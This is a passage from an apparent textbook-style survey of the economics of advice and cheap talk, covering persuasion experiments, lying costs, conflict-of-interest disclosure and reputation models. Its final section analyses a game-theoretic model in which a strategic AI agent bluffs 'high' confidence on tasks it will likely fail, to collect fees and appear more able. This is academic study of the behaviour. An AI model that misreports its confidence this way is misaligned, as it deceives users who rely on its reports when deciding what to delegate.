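The sender begins by choosing a reporting rule, which the receiver sees. He then learns the ball's colour and can secretly change what the rule prescribes for it. The message comes from the original rule with probability ρ and from the revised one otherwise, so ρ measures his commitment and works like credibility in the model of weak institutions. The possible messages are "red", "blue" and a neutral one. In half of the treatments he can send any of them, whatever the colour. In the others he can't name the wrong colour, but he can still withhold the colour by sending the neutral message.

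When the receiver can't check claims, more commitment should mean more information. A sender who can revise his rule always says "red", so the receiver should ignore him if ρ is too low, just as a judge should ignore a prosecutor whose credibility is too low. The threshold here is 1/2 because there are two blue balls for each red one.

When claims can be checked, the prediction is the reverse. A sender with no commitment proves that the ball is red whenever it is, so the receiver can infer from a neutral message that the ball is blue. A fully committed sender does better by never proving that a ball is red and revealing half of the blue ones. After a neutral message, the ball is then red half of the time, so the receiver is willing to guess red. Overall, she guesses red two thirds of the time, just as she does when a committed sender can lie.

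The prosecutor could do the same by committing to publish proof of innocence for 40 of the 70 innocent defendants and to stay silent about everyone else. He would again win 60 convictions without forging anything. Unforgeable evidence therefore protects the judge only because the prosecutor, without such a commitment, would show her any proof of guilt he had.

Some commitment is needed for this to work. The neutral message comes from a red ball with probability ρ, when the sender is held to his rule. Even if his rule admits to every blue ball, he will hide one whenever he gets the chance to revise, which happens with probability 1 − ρ. As there are two blue balls, the receiver guesses red after the neutral message only if

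ρ ≥ 2(1 − ρ)

so ρ must be at least 2/3. Below that level everything comes out.

The revised working paper describes 24 sessions with 384 undergraduates at New York University. Each student kept the same role for 25 paid rounds, with a new randomly drawn partner each round and full feedback after it. The analysis uses the last ten rounds and measures information by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make after seeing the sender's message. A correlation of 1 means she would always be right, and 0 means the messages would never change her guess.

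| | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Checkable, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Not checkable, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Not checkable, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

As theory predicts, commitment increased the information transmitted when senders could lie and reduced it when they could not. But the increase was 68 percent of the predicted size, and the reduction only 26 percent.

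Senders showed some honesty at ρ = 0.2, even though the measured value was zero. A message that raises the probability of red from 1/3 to just under 1/2 is informative, but the measure doesn't count it because it doesn't change a Bayesian's guess. When Fréchette and colleagues looked at beliefs directly, they found that the messages would lead a Bayesian to put the probability of red at 0.41 on average when the ball was red and 0.30 when it was blue. If the messages carried no information, the two figures would be equal.

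The same people also behaved differently once they knew the colour. With ρ = 0.8 and no checking, the average correlation was 0.43 for the rules that senders announced and 0.02 for the revised rules. With checking, it was 0.83 for the announced rules and 0.99 for the revised ones. Senders made promises when they had something to gain and broke them when they could. This is good evidence that they understood what commitment was for, because a general taste for honesty would not lower the correlation in one case and raise it in the other.

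Receivers understood this too, and paid much more attention to the announced rule when the sender was bound by it than when ρ was only 0.2. But they were far from perfect Bayesians. In an early treatment with 70 subjects, full commitment and only the messages "red" and "blue", Fréchette and colleagues found that receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when red was more likely than not, and 11 percent when it was less likely. The wording of the message also swayed them, although it should have made no difference. When the probability of red was at least 1/2, they guessed red after 62 percent of "red" messages but only 38 percent of "blue" ones.

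This matters for the prosecutor's solution, which relies on the judge convicting when she is exactly indifferent. Fréchette and colleagues note that in two other persuasion experiments, by Nguyen and by Au and Li, receivers with a belief of 0.5 did what the sender wanted only about half the time. A sender facing such people should be somewhat more truthful than the theory implies. He should still hide something, because senders earned more from partial honesty than from complete honesty, and least from saying nothing useful.

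### Why checking helped more than it should

The largest departure from theory is in the last column of the table. Under full commitment, the correlation should be the same whether or not the receiver can check the evidence, but it was 0.77 when the receiver could check and 0.34 when the receiver could not.

Receivers' mistakes explain only about a third of the gap. Fréchette and colleagues calculated that if senders had responded optimally to how receivers actually behaved, the correlations would have been 0.75 and 0.60. This makes the behaviour of senders who could lie even harder to explain, since they should have been more informative than predicted but were less informative. A dislike of lying would also have made them more informative.

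Fréchette and colleagues propose instead that some senders are *commitment blind*: they choose a rule as though they could not commit to it. If such a sender can lie, he announces that he will say "red" whatever happens, and the receiver ignores him. If he can't lie, he announces that he will prove the ball is red whenever it is, so the receiver always learns the color. The same mistake therefore reduces what the receiver learns in the first case and increases it in the second.

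They could look for this directly at ρ = 0.8, where they saw each sender choose both with and without commitment. About 30 percent of the choices fitted the description when claims could not be checked, and 33 percent when they could. For full commitment, they had to rely on a statistical model that combines the typical strategies in each treatment with random errors. The model reproduces between 70 and 80 percent of the gap, but this is weaker support than those figures suggest, because the typical strategies come from the same data the model is used to explain.

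Whatever the cause, Fréchette and colleagues conclude from the gap that there is more reason to make misreporting difficult than the theory suggests. In the laboratory, checking the claims of an adviser who was already bound to a rule more than doubled the correlation, whereas a regulator who relied on the theory would see no point in checking them.

### What an adviser can offer for checking

The computer in this experiment made false claims impossible, and everyone knew it. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to check whether claims are true. In Milgrom's model, a statement counts as evidence only if the salesman could not make it when it is false. A demonstration meets this condition if the customer can see the product work.

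The same standard applies to an expert or an automated adviser. A citation passes if the reader can open the source and find the passage, though this shows only that the source contains the claim, not that the claim is right. A mathematical proof passes if the reader, or a program she trusts, can verify each step, and a test result passes if someone else can rerun the test. "I am 90 percent sure" and "I searched and found nothing against it" do not pass, because the adviser could say either regardless of what he knew.

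Checking each item doesn't reveal how the adviser selected them. In one version of Milgrom's model, the salesman reports his most favourable data and withholds the rest. Suppose a drug has had ten trials, each favourable with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.2 if it doesn't. The adviser has room to report only three, and reports three genuine, favourable trials. If the adviser picked them at random, this report is 64 times as likely for a drug that works as for one that doesn't. If the adviser picked the best three, it is only about three times as likely, because even a useless drug will have three or more favourable trials out of ten about 32 percent of the time.

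If the adviser has room for all ten trials and the reader knows there were ten, she can count each missing trial as unfavourable, so he gains nothing by leaving any out. If she doesn't know how many trials he found, she is like the investors in Dye's model, who can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news. A list of all the trials would then help her more than another favourable citation.

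## Lying costs, honest advisers and credulous listeners

Most advisers show listeners no evidence they could check, such as a list of trials. Cheap-talk theory implies that if such an adviser's bias is large enough, his messages should carry no information, but in laboratory experiments they usually carry some. Economists call this *overcommunication*, meaning that messages are more informative than the most informative equilibrium allows.

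Cai and Wang (2003) measured it in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2006. Their subjects, mostly students at UCLA, played a game like the department head's. A computer drew the number 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed it to the sender, who sent the receiver a number. The receiver then chose an action a from 1 to 9. With s for the true number and b for the bias, the payoffs were

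receiver's points = 110 − 10 × |a − s|^1.4

sender's points = 110 − 10 × |a − s − b|^1.4

No two people played each other twice, and both players saw the true number after each round. In theory, senders should reveal everything at a bias of 0.5 and nothing at a bias of 4. The table gives the correlations in the most informative equilibrium and then those Cai and Wang observed.

| Bias | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
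|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.21 |

Communication became less informative as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But whenever theory ruled out full revelation, senders revealed more and receivers relied on them more than the theory predicted. This is clearest at a bias of 4, where the predicted correlations are all zero. In the two middle rows, the predicted correlation between state and message depends partly on an assumption about which numbers senders use when they are being vague.

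In 44 percent of the cases where a sender with a bias of 4 said "5", the true number was 1. Across all such cases, it averaged 3.25. At those frequencies, a receiver who believed the message and chose 5 would expect about 70 points, while one who chose 3 would expect about 80. Receivers could therefore benefit from the messages by discounting them properly, but many did not. At this bias, receivers averaged 65.8 points, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders averaged 36.9 points, more than the predicted 29.5.

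Cai and Wang found no clear movement towards equilibrium as subjects gained experience over a session of 31 rounds. The results also hardly changed when senders had only a rough indication of the true number, so receivers weren't simply deferring to an expert.

### What happens when lying costs something

One explanation is that lying isn't free. A false report can lead to a fine after an audit, and it takes work to falsify accounts. Neither applies in the laboratory, but some people also dislike lying. Kartik adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model. In example A, if the department head claims that his project needs m, his loss becomes

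sender's loss = (a − θ − 0.1)² + k(m − θ)²

where k measures how much lying costs him. With k = 0 this is cheap talk.

Suppose the finance director can work out the head's true need θ from his claim, and grants exactly that. He is then 0.1 short of what he wants, so a slightly larger grant is worth 2b to him per unit. A slightly larger claim costs him 2k(m − θ) per unit, which rises with the size of the lie. The two balance when

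m − θ = b/k

If k = 1, the head adds 0.1. A head who needs 0.5 asks for 0.6, and the director subtracts 0.1 and grants 0.5. If he asked for 0.5, she would grant only 0.4. Unlike the car seller who added 10 and then had reason to add 20, the head has no reason to add more, because the extra lying cost would exceed his gain from a larger grant.

Heads at the bottom of the scale exaggerate less. One who needs nothing tells the truth, because the director would identify him anyway and a lie would be wasted. From there the exaggeration builds up according to the formula

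θ = m − (b/k)(1 − e^(−km/b))

The head cannot keep exaggerating in this way near the top of the scale. If he needs 0.95, he would have to claim 1.05, which the director knows is impossible. With k = 1, every head who needs more than 0.86 therefore claims 1, and the director grants each of them 0.93. Kartik proves that some bunching of this kind remains however large k is, as long as the scale has a maximum and heads who need more never claim less.

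Applied to example A, his formulas give the following results. The head's loss includes what his lies cost him.

| Cost of lying, k | Director learns the exact need up to | Exaggeration just below that point | Director's expected loss | Head's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cheap talk, two words) | never | n/a | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.0045 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.019 |
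| 4 | 0.96 | 0.025 | less than 0.0001 | 0.012 |

A higher cost of lying reduces exaggeration and lets the director identify more of the heads. The head gains too, because he benefits more from better-informed grants than he loses by lying. He would lose even less, only 0.01, if he could commit to telling the truth. At k = 1, nearly half of his loss comes from the cost of exaggerations that deceive no one.

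A cost of lying can also make talk informative where cheap talk conveys nothing, as with a head who wants 0.3 more than his project needs. In Kartik's example, a sender conveys some information whenever b is less than k + 1/4, so this head does so for any k above 0.05.

The judge in example B is harder to help. Suppose a false accusation costs the prosecutor half of what a conviction is worth to him. If she convicted everyone he accused, he would accuse everyone, and she would ignore his accusations. In equilibrium, he accuses the 30 guilty defendants in every 100 and 30 of the innocent ones. She convicts half of those he accuses, so a false accusation gains him, on average, exactly what it costs. She is still right only 70 percent of the time. He tells the truth only if a false accusation costs him more than a conviction is worth.

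### Conscience or limited foresight

The other explanation of overcommunication is that people reason only a few steps ahead. In a *level-k* model, k is the number of these steps and is unrelated to Kartik's k. A level-0 sender tells the truth, and a level-0 receiver believes him. A level-1 sender exaggerates because he assumes the receiver is level 0. A level-1 receiver expects this and discounts what he says, a level-2 sender allows for her discount, and so on.

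Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, set out what each type would say in a game with states 1 to 5. With a bias of 2, the messages are as follows:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 says | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Level 1 says | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Level 2 says | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Level 3 says | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each step of reasoning removes some information, and after three steps none is left. People who mostly stop after one or two steps will therefore overcommunicate even if nobody minds lying.

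This game comes from an eye-tracking study that recorded every four milliseconds where senders were looking. In a draft of *Pinocchio's Pupil*, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2006) reasoned that senders who felt guilty about costing the receiver money would look at the receiver's payoffs on the screen. Senders spent only about half as long looking at the receiver's payoffs as at their own. Their pupils widened when they misreported the state, and more so for bigger lies. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that working out how much to lie is hard.

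Pupil size alone can't answer the question, because stress also widens pupils. The argument therefore depends on where senders looked, but a person can feel bad about a lie without checking how much the victim loses. The abstract of the published article (2010) reports that senders' eye movements fitted a level-k model. The eye movements also gave senders away, and according to *Pinocchio's Pupil*, receivers who combined them with the messages could hypothetically have earned 16 to 21 percent more.

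Hsieh and Wang repeated the game with 118 students in Taiwan, without the eye tracker. When there was no bias, senders told the truth in all but 8 of 245 cases. Across all the biases, Hsieh and Wang classified 39 percent of senders as level 1 and only 12 to 14 percent as level 0. In a simpler version with three states, the share at level 1 fell to 25 percent, more senders reached level 2, and behaviour came closer to equilibrium. This suggests that difficulty matters, though everyone played the simpler version second and may have learned from the first.

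*Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) compares the two explanations directly in an experiment. A sender learned whether a colour was blue or green, each equally likely. He could say "blue", "green" or "either blue or green", and the receiver then chose X, Y or Z. The table gives the sender's points first and the receiver's second.

| Receiver's choice | If the colour is blue | If the colour is green |
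|---|---|---|
| X | 80, 80 | 30, 10 |
| Y | 10, 10 | 10, 80 |
| Z | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

If the sender revealed the colour, the receiver would choose Y for green, which is the sender's worst outcome. In equilibrium he therefore reveals nothing, she always chooses Z, and they each get 50 points. Receivers in the experiment averaged 57.6 points, so they were getting some information from the senders.

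To find out why, Lafky and colleagues had 160 students at a university in Hong Kong play in teams of two. Before choosing, each student told their teammate what to do, what to expect from the other side and why. The computer then picked one teammate's choice at random, so both had a reason to explain their advice properly.

Senders who saw blue said so 93 percent of the time. Of those who saw green, 4 percent said "green", 53 percent said "either" and 43 percent said "blue". Overall, 85 percent of messages were the most profitable choice given what the sender expected the receiver to do. Only 7 percent of senders expected the receiver to ignore them, as would happen in equilibrium. When senders explained their choices in writing, 95 percent mentioned earnings and 6 percent mentioned a wish to be truthful.

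The figure of 85 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. When the colour is green and the receiver takes words literally, "either" is a selfish sender's best message, but it is also true, so an honest sender could choose it too. The senders' mistakes are better evidence. When the colour was green, 30 percent of messages were not the most profitable ones, and four fifths of these were lies. Senders who disliked lying should have erred towards true messages instead.

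The same students also had to report the lower of two dice, and they earned more for reporting a higher number. Although the true number was on record, 58 percent falsely claimed the maximum and only 28 percent told the truth. When Lafky and colleagues averaged the results within groups of students who had played together, those who were honest about the dice avoided lies in the colour game 89 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the others. Much of this difference came from students saying "either", which suggests that they were somewhat reluctant to say something false but had little desire to inform. When the researchers compared individual students, they found almost no relationship between honesty in the two tasks.

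Kindness toward the receiver did not explain the results either. Senders behaved much the same in rounds where they knew the outcome would not affect the receiver's pay. Lafky and colleagues conclude that limited strategic thinking is the main cause of overcommunication. Their evidence supports this for small stakes in a game that students may have treated as a contest. People explaining a move to a teammate may also leave out moral reasons they have. Lafky and colleagues themselves cite an earlier experiment by Uri Gneezy in which people lied less when the lie would hurt someone else.

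### When some listeners believe every word

A receiver who took "either" literally chose Z and got 50 points. But senders rarely said "either" unless the colour was green, so choosing Y would have earned her about 74 points on average. Receivers still chose Z most often.

Kartik shows that the presence of such credulous listeners works much like a cost of lying. Suppose the department head doesn't know whether he is dealing with a sceptical director or, with probability q, a credulous one who grants whatever he claims. His expected loss is

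(1 − q)(a − θ − b)² + q(m − θ − b)²

where a is what a sceptical director grants. The second term plays the part of the lying cost, with k equal to q/(1 − q). The difference is that his cheapest claim is now what he wants, θ + b, and no longer the truth. He hesitates to exaggerate beyond that because a credulous director would give him more than he wants. The same balancing of gains and costs as before now gives an exaggeration of

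m − θ = b/q

away from the ends of the scale. If half of directors are credulous, a head who needs 0.4 asks for about 0.6. A sceptical director grants him 0.4 and a credulous one grants 0.6. He wanted 0.5, which is what he gets on average.

The head's exaggeration deceives credulous directors but not sceptical ones. When half the directors are credulous, a credulous director's expected loss is 0.033 and a sceptical one's is 0.001. If all directors were sceptical and the head had no other reason to limit his claims, each would have an expected loss of 0.031, so sceptical directors gain from the presence of credulous ones. Even credulous directors do better than they would with no advice, when their expected loss would be 0.083.

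The share recommendations that Malmendier and Shanthikumar studied had a mixed audience of this kind, with sceptical large traders and trusting small ones. Wang and colleagues use a complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission to describe the case of Henry Blodget, an analyst at Merrill Lynch. According to the complaint, he never gave an Internet share either of the two lowest ratings on a five-point scale between 1999 and 2001. He publicly kept a favourable rating on one company after its share price had fallen from about $23 to $4, while disparaging the company in emails to colleagues. Regulators later barred him from the industry for life and fined him $4 million.

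### Telling the listener about the conflict

If listeners are too trusting, an obvious remedy is to make the adviser disclose his conflict of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can make matters worse. Listeners generally discounted biased advice too little even when they knew about the conflict, and advisers could respond to disclosure by exaggerating more. Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the added exaggeration. An adviser who has warned his listener may feel morally free to exaggerate, and he may also exaggerate to offset the discount he now expects.

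Both reasons fit the models above. Moral licence lowers the cost of lying k, and halving k doubles the exaggeration b/k. A warning that turns some credulous listeners into sceptics lowers their share q. If q fell from a half to a quarter, the exaggeration b/q would rise from 0.2 towards 0.4. The listeners who became sceptics would be much better off, but those who stayed credulous would be misled by almost twice as much. The average overestimate across all listeners would still be about 0.1, because half as many people would each be wrong by about twice as much.

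Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied the two mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* and again found that disclosure could make advisers' advice more biased.

Disclosure can backfire even if everyone is fully rational and lying is free, a possibility Li and Madarász studied in 2008. A variant of example A shows how. Suppose the director doesn't know whether the head is a spender, who wants 0.1 more than the project needs, or a saver, who wants 0.1 less, and the two are equally likely. The spender says "large" when the need is above 0.4, and the saver when it is above 0.6. Because their biases are opposite, the director can grant 0.26 for "modest" and 0.74 for "large", and the midpoint between the two grants stays at 0.5. Her expected loss is 0.026.

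If the head has to reveal his type, the game becomes ordinary cheap talk again. With a known spender, the cutoff moves to 0.3, her loss rises to 0.031, and his rises from 0.026 to 0.041. With a bias of 0.3 in either direction, disclosure would end communication altogether and raise her loss from 0.058 to 0.083.

This argument applies only when the listener does not know which way the adviser leans. It does not justify letting a salesman hide his commission, because customers already know that he wants them to buy. They may not know how strongly he wants it, and disclosing the commission helps if they use that information to discount his advice by the right amount.

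Later experiments differ on how often disclosure backfires. Some suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They argue that a disclosed conflict is still dangerous in settings such as medicine. This is a reasonable objection to applying the favourable results to doctors, but it is weaker for a salesman whose customers already suspect him.

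Many of these advisers also have to think about future clients. In Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins. The advisers had a reason to overstate the value of one jar, but they also had a reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients.

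## Reputation: advice given repeatedly

An adviser who expects more questions from the same client has a reason to tell the truth now, provided the client later learns whether he was right. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a client who is unsure of the adviser's motives and can judge him only by what he does. The adviser then benefits from building a record of accurate and valuable reports, but in some situations he also benefits from using the trust he has earned to mislead the client.

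### A friend or an enemy

In Sobel's model the adviser is either a friend, who tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the opposite of what the receiver wants. Suppose an officer has to defend two roads, and an informer tells her which one the attackers will use. Without him she would consider the roads equally likely. She thinks the informer is loyal with probability 0.8 and a double agent with probability 0.2. She divides her troops between the roads, and

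her loss = stakes × (share of troops on the wrong road)²

A double agent gains whatever the commander loses. The commander's best plan is to send each of the two roads a share of her troops equal to the probability of an attack there. If she knows nothing, she sends half to each and loses a quarter of the stakes.

There will be two attacks, with stakes of 1 and then 10, and after each one she learns which road the attackers used. A double agent lies about the second attack because he no longer needs her trust afterward. If she still thinks he is loyal with probability 0.8, she sends 80 percent of her troops to the road he names, and he gains 10 × 0.8², or 6.4. If she caught him lying the first time, she ignores him, and he gains only 2.5.

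At the first attack, if she expects even a double agent to be truthful, she sends everyone to the road he names. A double agent would gain 1 now and 2.5 later by lying, a total of 3.5. By telling the truth he gains nothing now and 6.4 later, so he tells the truth, as she expected.

With stakes x₁ and x₂, a double agent is certain to tell the truth at the first attack only if

x₁ ≤ (0.8² − 0.25) × x₂ = 0.39x₂

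The left side is what he gains from a lie that she fully believes, and the right side is the value to him of being believed later. With higher stakes at the first attack, he begins to lie, though only some of the time until the stakes rise further. If he always told the truth, she would believe him completely, and he would gain by lying. He wouldn't always lie either, because a single true report would then prove his loyalty, which might be worth more to him than the lie.

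| Stakes at the first attack | Stakes at the second attack | How often a double agent is truthful at first | Probability that he is loyal, after one true report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | always | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2 | 77% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1 | 17% | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1 | never | 1.00 |

In the top row, the officer learns nothing about the informer from the true report, because a double agent would have made it too. Twenty true reports about minor raids would be no better than one. A good record is therefore weaker evidence when the stakes rise. To judge how strong that evidence is, she has to ask what an enemy would have gained by lying in those earlier reports.

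She is still better off with the informer than without him. At the first attack, even a double agent gives her accurate advice. At the second, her expected loss is 1.6 if she listens to him and 2.5 if she doesn't.

A lie exposes the double agent completely only because loyal informers never make mistakes. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque dropped this assumption in 1992. If loyal informers are wrong 10 percent of the time and double agents always report the opposite of what they believe, one false report lowers the probability of loyalty from 0.8 to 0.31.

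### How people handle a long record

Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested this in a game of 20 periods, in which period 5 counted for more than the others. Each receiver faced the same sender throughout. The sender was either benevolent and always told the truth, or malevolent, with interests opposed to the receiver's. In each period the receiver reported her belief about the state and then learned whether the sender had lied.

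Ettinger and Jehiel found that malevolent senders used the double agent's tactic about a quarter of the time, telling the truth until period 5 and then lying. This tactic earned more on average than the other strategies they observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught their sender in a lie showed no special caution in period 5.

These results do not fit the standard equilibrium. Ettinger and Jehiel explain them with a model in which three quarters of the subjects reason coarsely. A coarse receiver might know that malevolent senders lie roughly half the time, but overlook that they choose when to lie. Suppose one sender in five is benevolent. After four true reports, this receiver puts the probability that the sender is benevolent at 0.8, because someone who lied at random half the time would rarely tell the truth four times in a row. But if a quarter of malevolent senders tell the truth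 until period 5 and the rest lie earlier, the correct probability is 0.5.

Receivers in this experiment always found out about a lie. When receivers can't be sure they were lied to, a sender may be able to lie and keep his reputation. In another experiment, by Villeval and her co-authors, people with a reputation to protect replaced detectable lies with deniable ones.

### Misreporting to look unbiased

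Sobel assumes that the friend is honest. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) lets the friend choose whether to tell the truth, and finds that an adviser who wants exactly what the receiver wants may lie to her.

A minister is deciding how much to spend on a subsidy. Her economist may be independent and share her aims, or he may work for the industry and always want more spending. She considers the two equally likely. The right level of spending is 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the economist's evidence points to the right one three times out of four. She chooses a level between 0 and 1 and loses the square of her error. She later learns the right level, then asks the same economist about another subsidy.

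The second decision is the last, so an independent economist reports his evidence truthfully and an industry economist always says "spend". Suppose they do the same at the first decision. The minister then revises the probability that her economist is independent, which started at 0.5, as follows:

| First recommendation | Spending was right | Spending was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Spend" | 0.43 | 0.20 |
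| "Don't spend" | 1 | 1 |

An economist who says "spend" loses credibility even if he turns out to be right, because industry economists say it more often than independent ones. If he says "don't spend" and turns out to be wrong, the minister is still certain that he is independent.

Now consider an independent economist whose evidence favours spending. If he says so, the minister sets the level at 0.58, and if he lies, she sets it at 0.25. He thinks it should be 0.75, so the lie raises the expected loss from the first decision by 0.22. But the truth costs him credibility. If his evidence favours spending again next time, she will follow his advice less closely, and this raises the expected loss from the second decision by about 0.019. He therefore lies if the second decision matters more than about 12 times as much as the first. (The calculation assumes that an industry economist cares equally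 about the two decisions. If he cared much more about the second, he would sometimes say "don't spend" to improve his own reputation.)

The economist lies because he wants the minister to listen to him later, when he will again have her interests at heart, not because he wants to keep his job or be liked.

The more often independent economists say "don't spend" against their evidence, the more strongly "spend" suggests an industry economist, and the less weight the minister gives it. An honest "spend" then does less good, so independent economists have less reason to say it. Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough, the first recommendation conveys no information. In ordinary signalling, a stronger wish to stand out from bad advisers makes it easier to do so, but here a strong enough wish makes it impossible, because industry economists can just as easily say whatever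 independent economists say.

The first decision is then relatively unimportant by assumption, so losing the information does relatively little harm. The minister may also gain from tracking her economist's reputation, because an industry economist may give less biased advice to protect it, and she may learn which kind of economist she has. Morris shows that any of these effects can dominate.

His result depends on what the minister suspects. If she feared an enemy like Sobel's, who wants her to be wrong, accurate advice would not count against an honest economist. The result also requires the economist's evidence to be imperfect and impossible to prove. If his evidence were always right and he cared enough about the second decision, he could tell the truth in equilibrium, since the minister would take any wrong recommendation as proof of bias. A dislike of lying would also help the honest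 economist by giving him a reason to tell the truth even when she didn't believe him, though it seemed to have only a limited effect in the experiments on overcommunication.

### Misreporting to look well informed

Some advisers have no bias or stake in the decision and want only a reputation for accurate information. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show in *Reputational cheap talk* that even these advisers usually can't credibly report what they know.

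Suppose an investor asks an analyst whether a project will make a profit. Good analysts receive the right signal 90 percent of the time and mediocre ones 60 percent of the time. The two kinds are equally common, and the analyst doesn't know which kind he is, so he expects his signal to be right 75 percent of the time. Everyone knows beforehand that the project has an 80 percent chance of making a profit.

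The analyst's signal indicates a loss. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a profit is now 0.57, lower than before but still more than half. If the investor believes he is reporting his true signal, she will put the probability that he is a good analyst at 0.6 if he proves right and 0.2 if he proves wrong. He can therefore expect a reputation of 0.37 if he predicts a loss and 0.43 if he predicts a profit. He predicts a profit, as he would have with the opposite signal, so the investor learns nothing from his prediction.

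If she requires at least a 70 percent chance of a profit, this leads her to invest when she would have stayed out if she had known his signal.

In this example, the analyst tells the truth only if the prior probability of a profit is between 0.25 and 0.75. Outside that range, public opinion is a better guide than his own signal, and he does best by repeating it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this all-or-nothing outcome occurs because there are only two possible signals. When signals vary continuously, full honesty is impossible except in special cases.

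Suppose everyone expects inflation of about 3 percent, but a forecaster's own data point to 6 percent. If he trusts the data and the general expectation equally, his best estimate is 4.5 percent. If his clients believe that he reports his raw data, they will think better of the data the closer his number is to actual inflation, so he reports 4.5. But if they knew he was halving the distance from 3, they would double it to recover his data, and he would want to move his report even closer to 3. He would depart in this way from any rule that revealed his exact data, just as the adviser in cheap talk would depart from any fixed exaggeration.

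He can still say whether his data are above or below 3 percent. If the data and inflation are normally distributed, doing so truthfully is an equilibrium. A forecaster whose data show 6 percent expects inflation above 3 percent, so he would rather have clients think his data were above 3 percent too. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, vague messages can be credible when exact ones aren't, although here the adviser and his client have no conflict over what she should do.

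The loss of information benefits nobody on average. The client decides with less information, and later employers learn less about the forecaster's ability. If he values reputation in proportion to the probability of being good, his expected reputation is the same in every equilibrium. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that suitable payments could restore honesty if a contract could tie them to the message. Honesty is also possible when data are either perfect or worthless. A forecaster then does best to report what he saw, because any other number is practically certain to be wrong.

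### When honesty and ability are both in doubt

Someone who uses an AI system to write software may doubt both its loyalty, as the officer doubted her informer's, and its ability, as the investor doubted her analyst's. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who asks an AI agent how confident it is and then either gives it the task or does the task herself. The agent earns a fee whenever she delegates, whether or not it succeeds.

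In the numerical version, a finished task is worth 1 to the user. Doing it herself always works, but the effort lowers her payoff by 0.5. Delegating costs a fee of 0.1, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.85 if the task is easy for it and 0.15 if it is hard. She should therefore delegate only if the chance of success is at least 0.6. An able agent finds 80 percent of tasks easy, and a less able one 20 percent. The agent knows whether the task is easy and reports "high" or "low" confidence. Honest agents report truthfully, while strategic ones give whichever report earns them the most in fees over two rounds.

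The user sees the result only if she delegates. An agent that talks her out of delegating therefore loses the fee but also avoids a visible failure.

Suppose she believes that every agent is honest. She delegates after each "high", and because even easy tasks fail 15 percent of the time, she attributes any failure to bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task can then say "high", collect the fee and fail without looking dishonest. It would even look more able, because if she initially put the probability that the agent was able at 0.5, "high" would raise it to 0.8, while an honest "low" would reduce it to 0.2. So the agent bluffs, and universal honesty cannot be an equilibrium in either round.

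This differs from the informer's case, where a single lie exposed the double agent. The proof covers a two-round game and excludes equilibria whose last round leaves both sides worse off than they could be.

### When the agent overstates and when it understates

In the last round a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect, so it says "high" every time if the user might believe it. What it does in the first round depends on how much trust it would lose by failing. Suppose she thinks that the agent is honest with probability 0.5 and able with probability 0.5, and that strategic agents always say "high". Applying Bayes' rule gives:

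| | Probability honest | Probability able |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After "high" and a success | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| After "high" and a failure | 0.13 | 0.36 |

Success makes the agent look more able but slightly less honest, because strategic agents say "high" more often than honest ones. After a success, the principal will still delegate on a "high" report in the second round, but after a failure she won't.

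A bluff on a hard task therefore earns today's fee and has an 85 percent chance of losing tomorrow's. An honest "low" would keep tomorrow's fee safe, since she would take it as proof of honesty. Let δ be the weight the agent gives to today's fee and 1 − δ the weight on tomorrow's. It bluffs on every hard task if

δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ)

which means that δ must be above about 0.46.

A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. At the beliefs in the table, the formulas of Arghal and colleagues imply that it bluffs on about 65 percent of hard tasks. If it bluffed less, so many "low" reports would come from strategic agents that the user wouldn't trust an agent in the next round after it reported "low", and the report would earn the agent nothing. If it bluffed more, reporting "low" would again guarantee the next round's fee, and the patient agent would prefer to do that. The rate doesn't depend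 on how patient the agent is, as long as δ is below 0.46. Greater patience changes how often the user gives the agent another chance.

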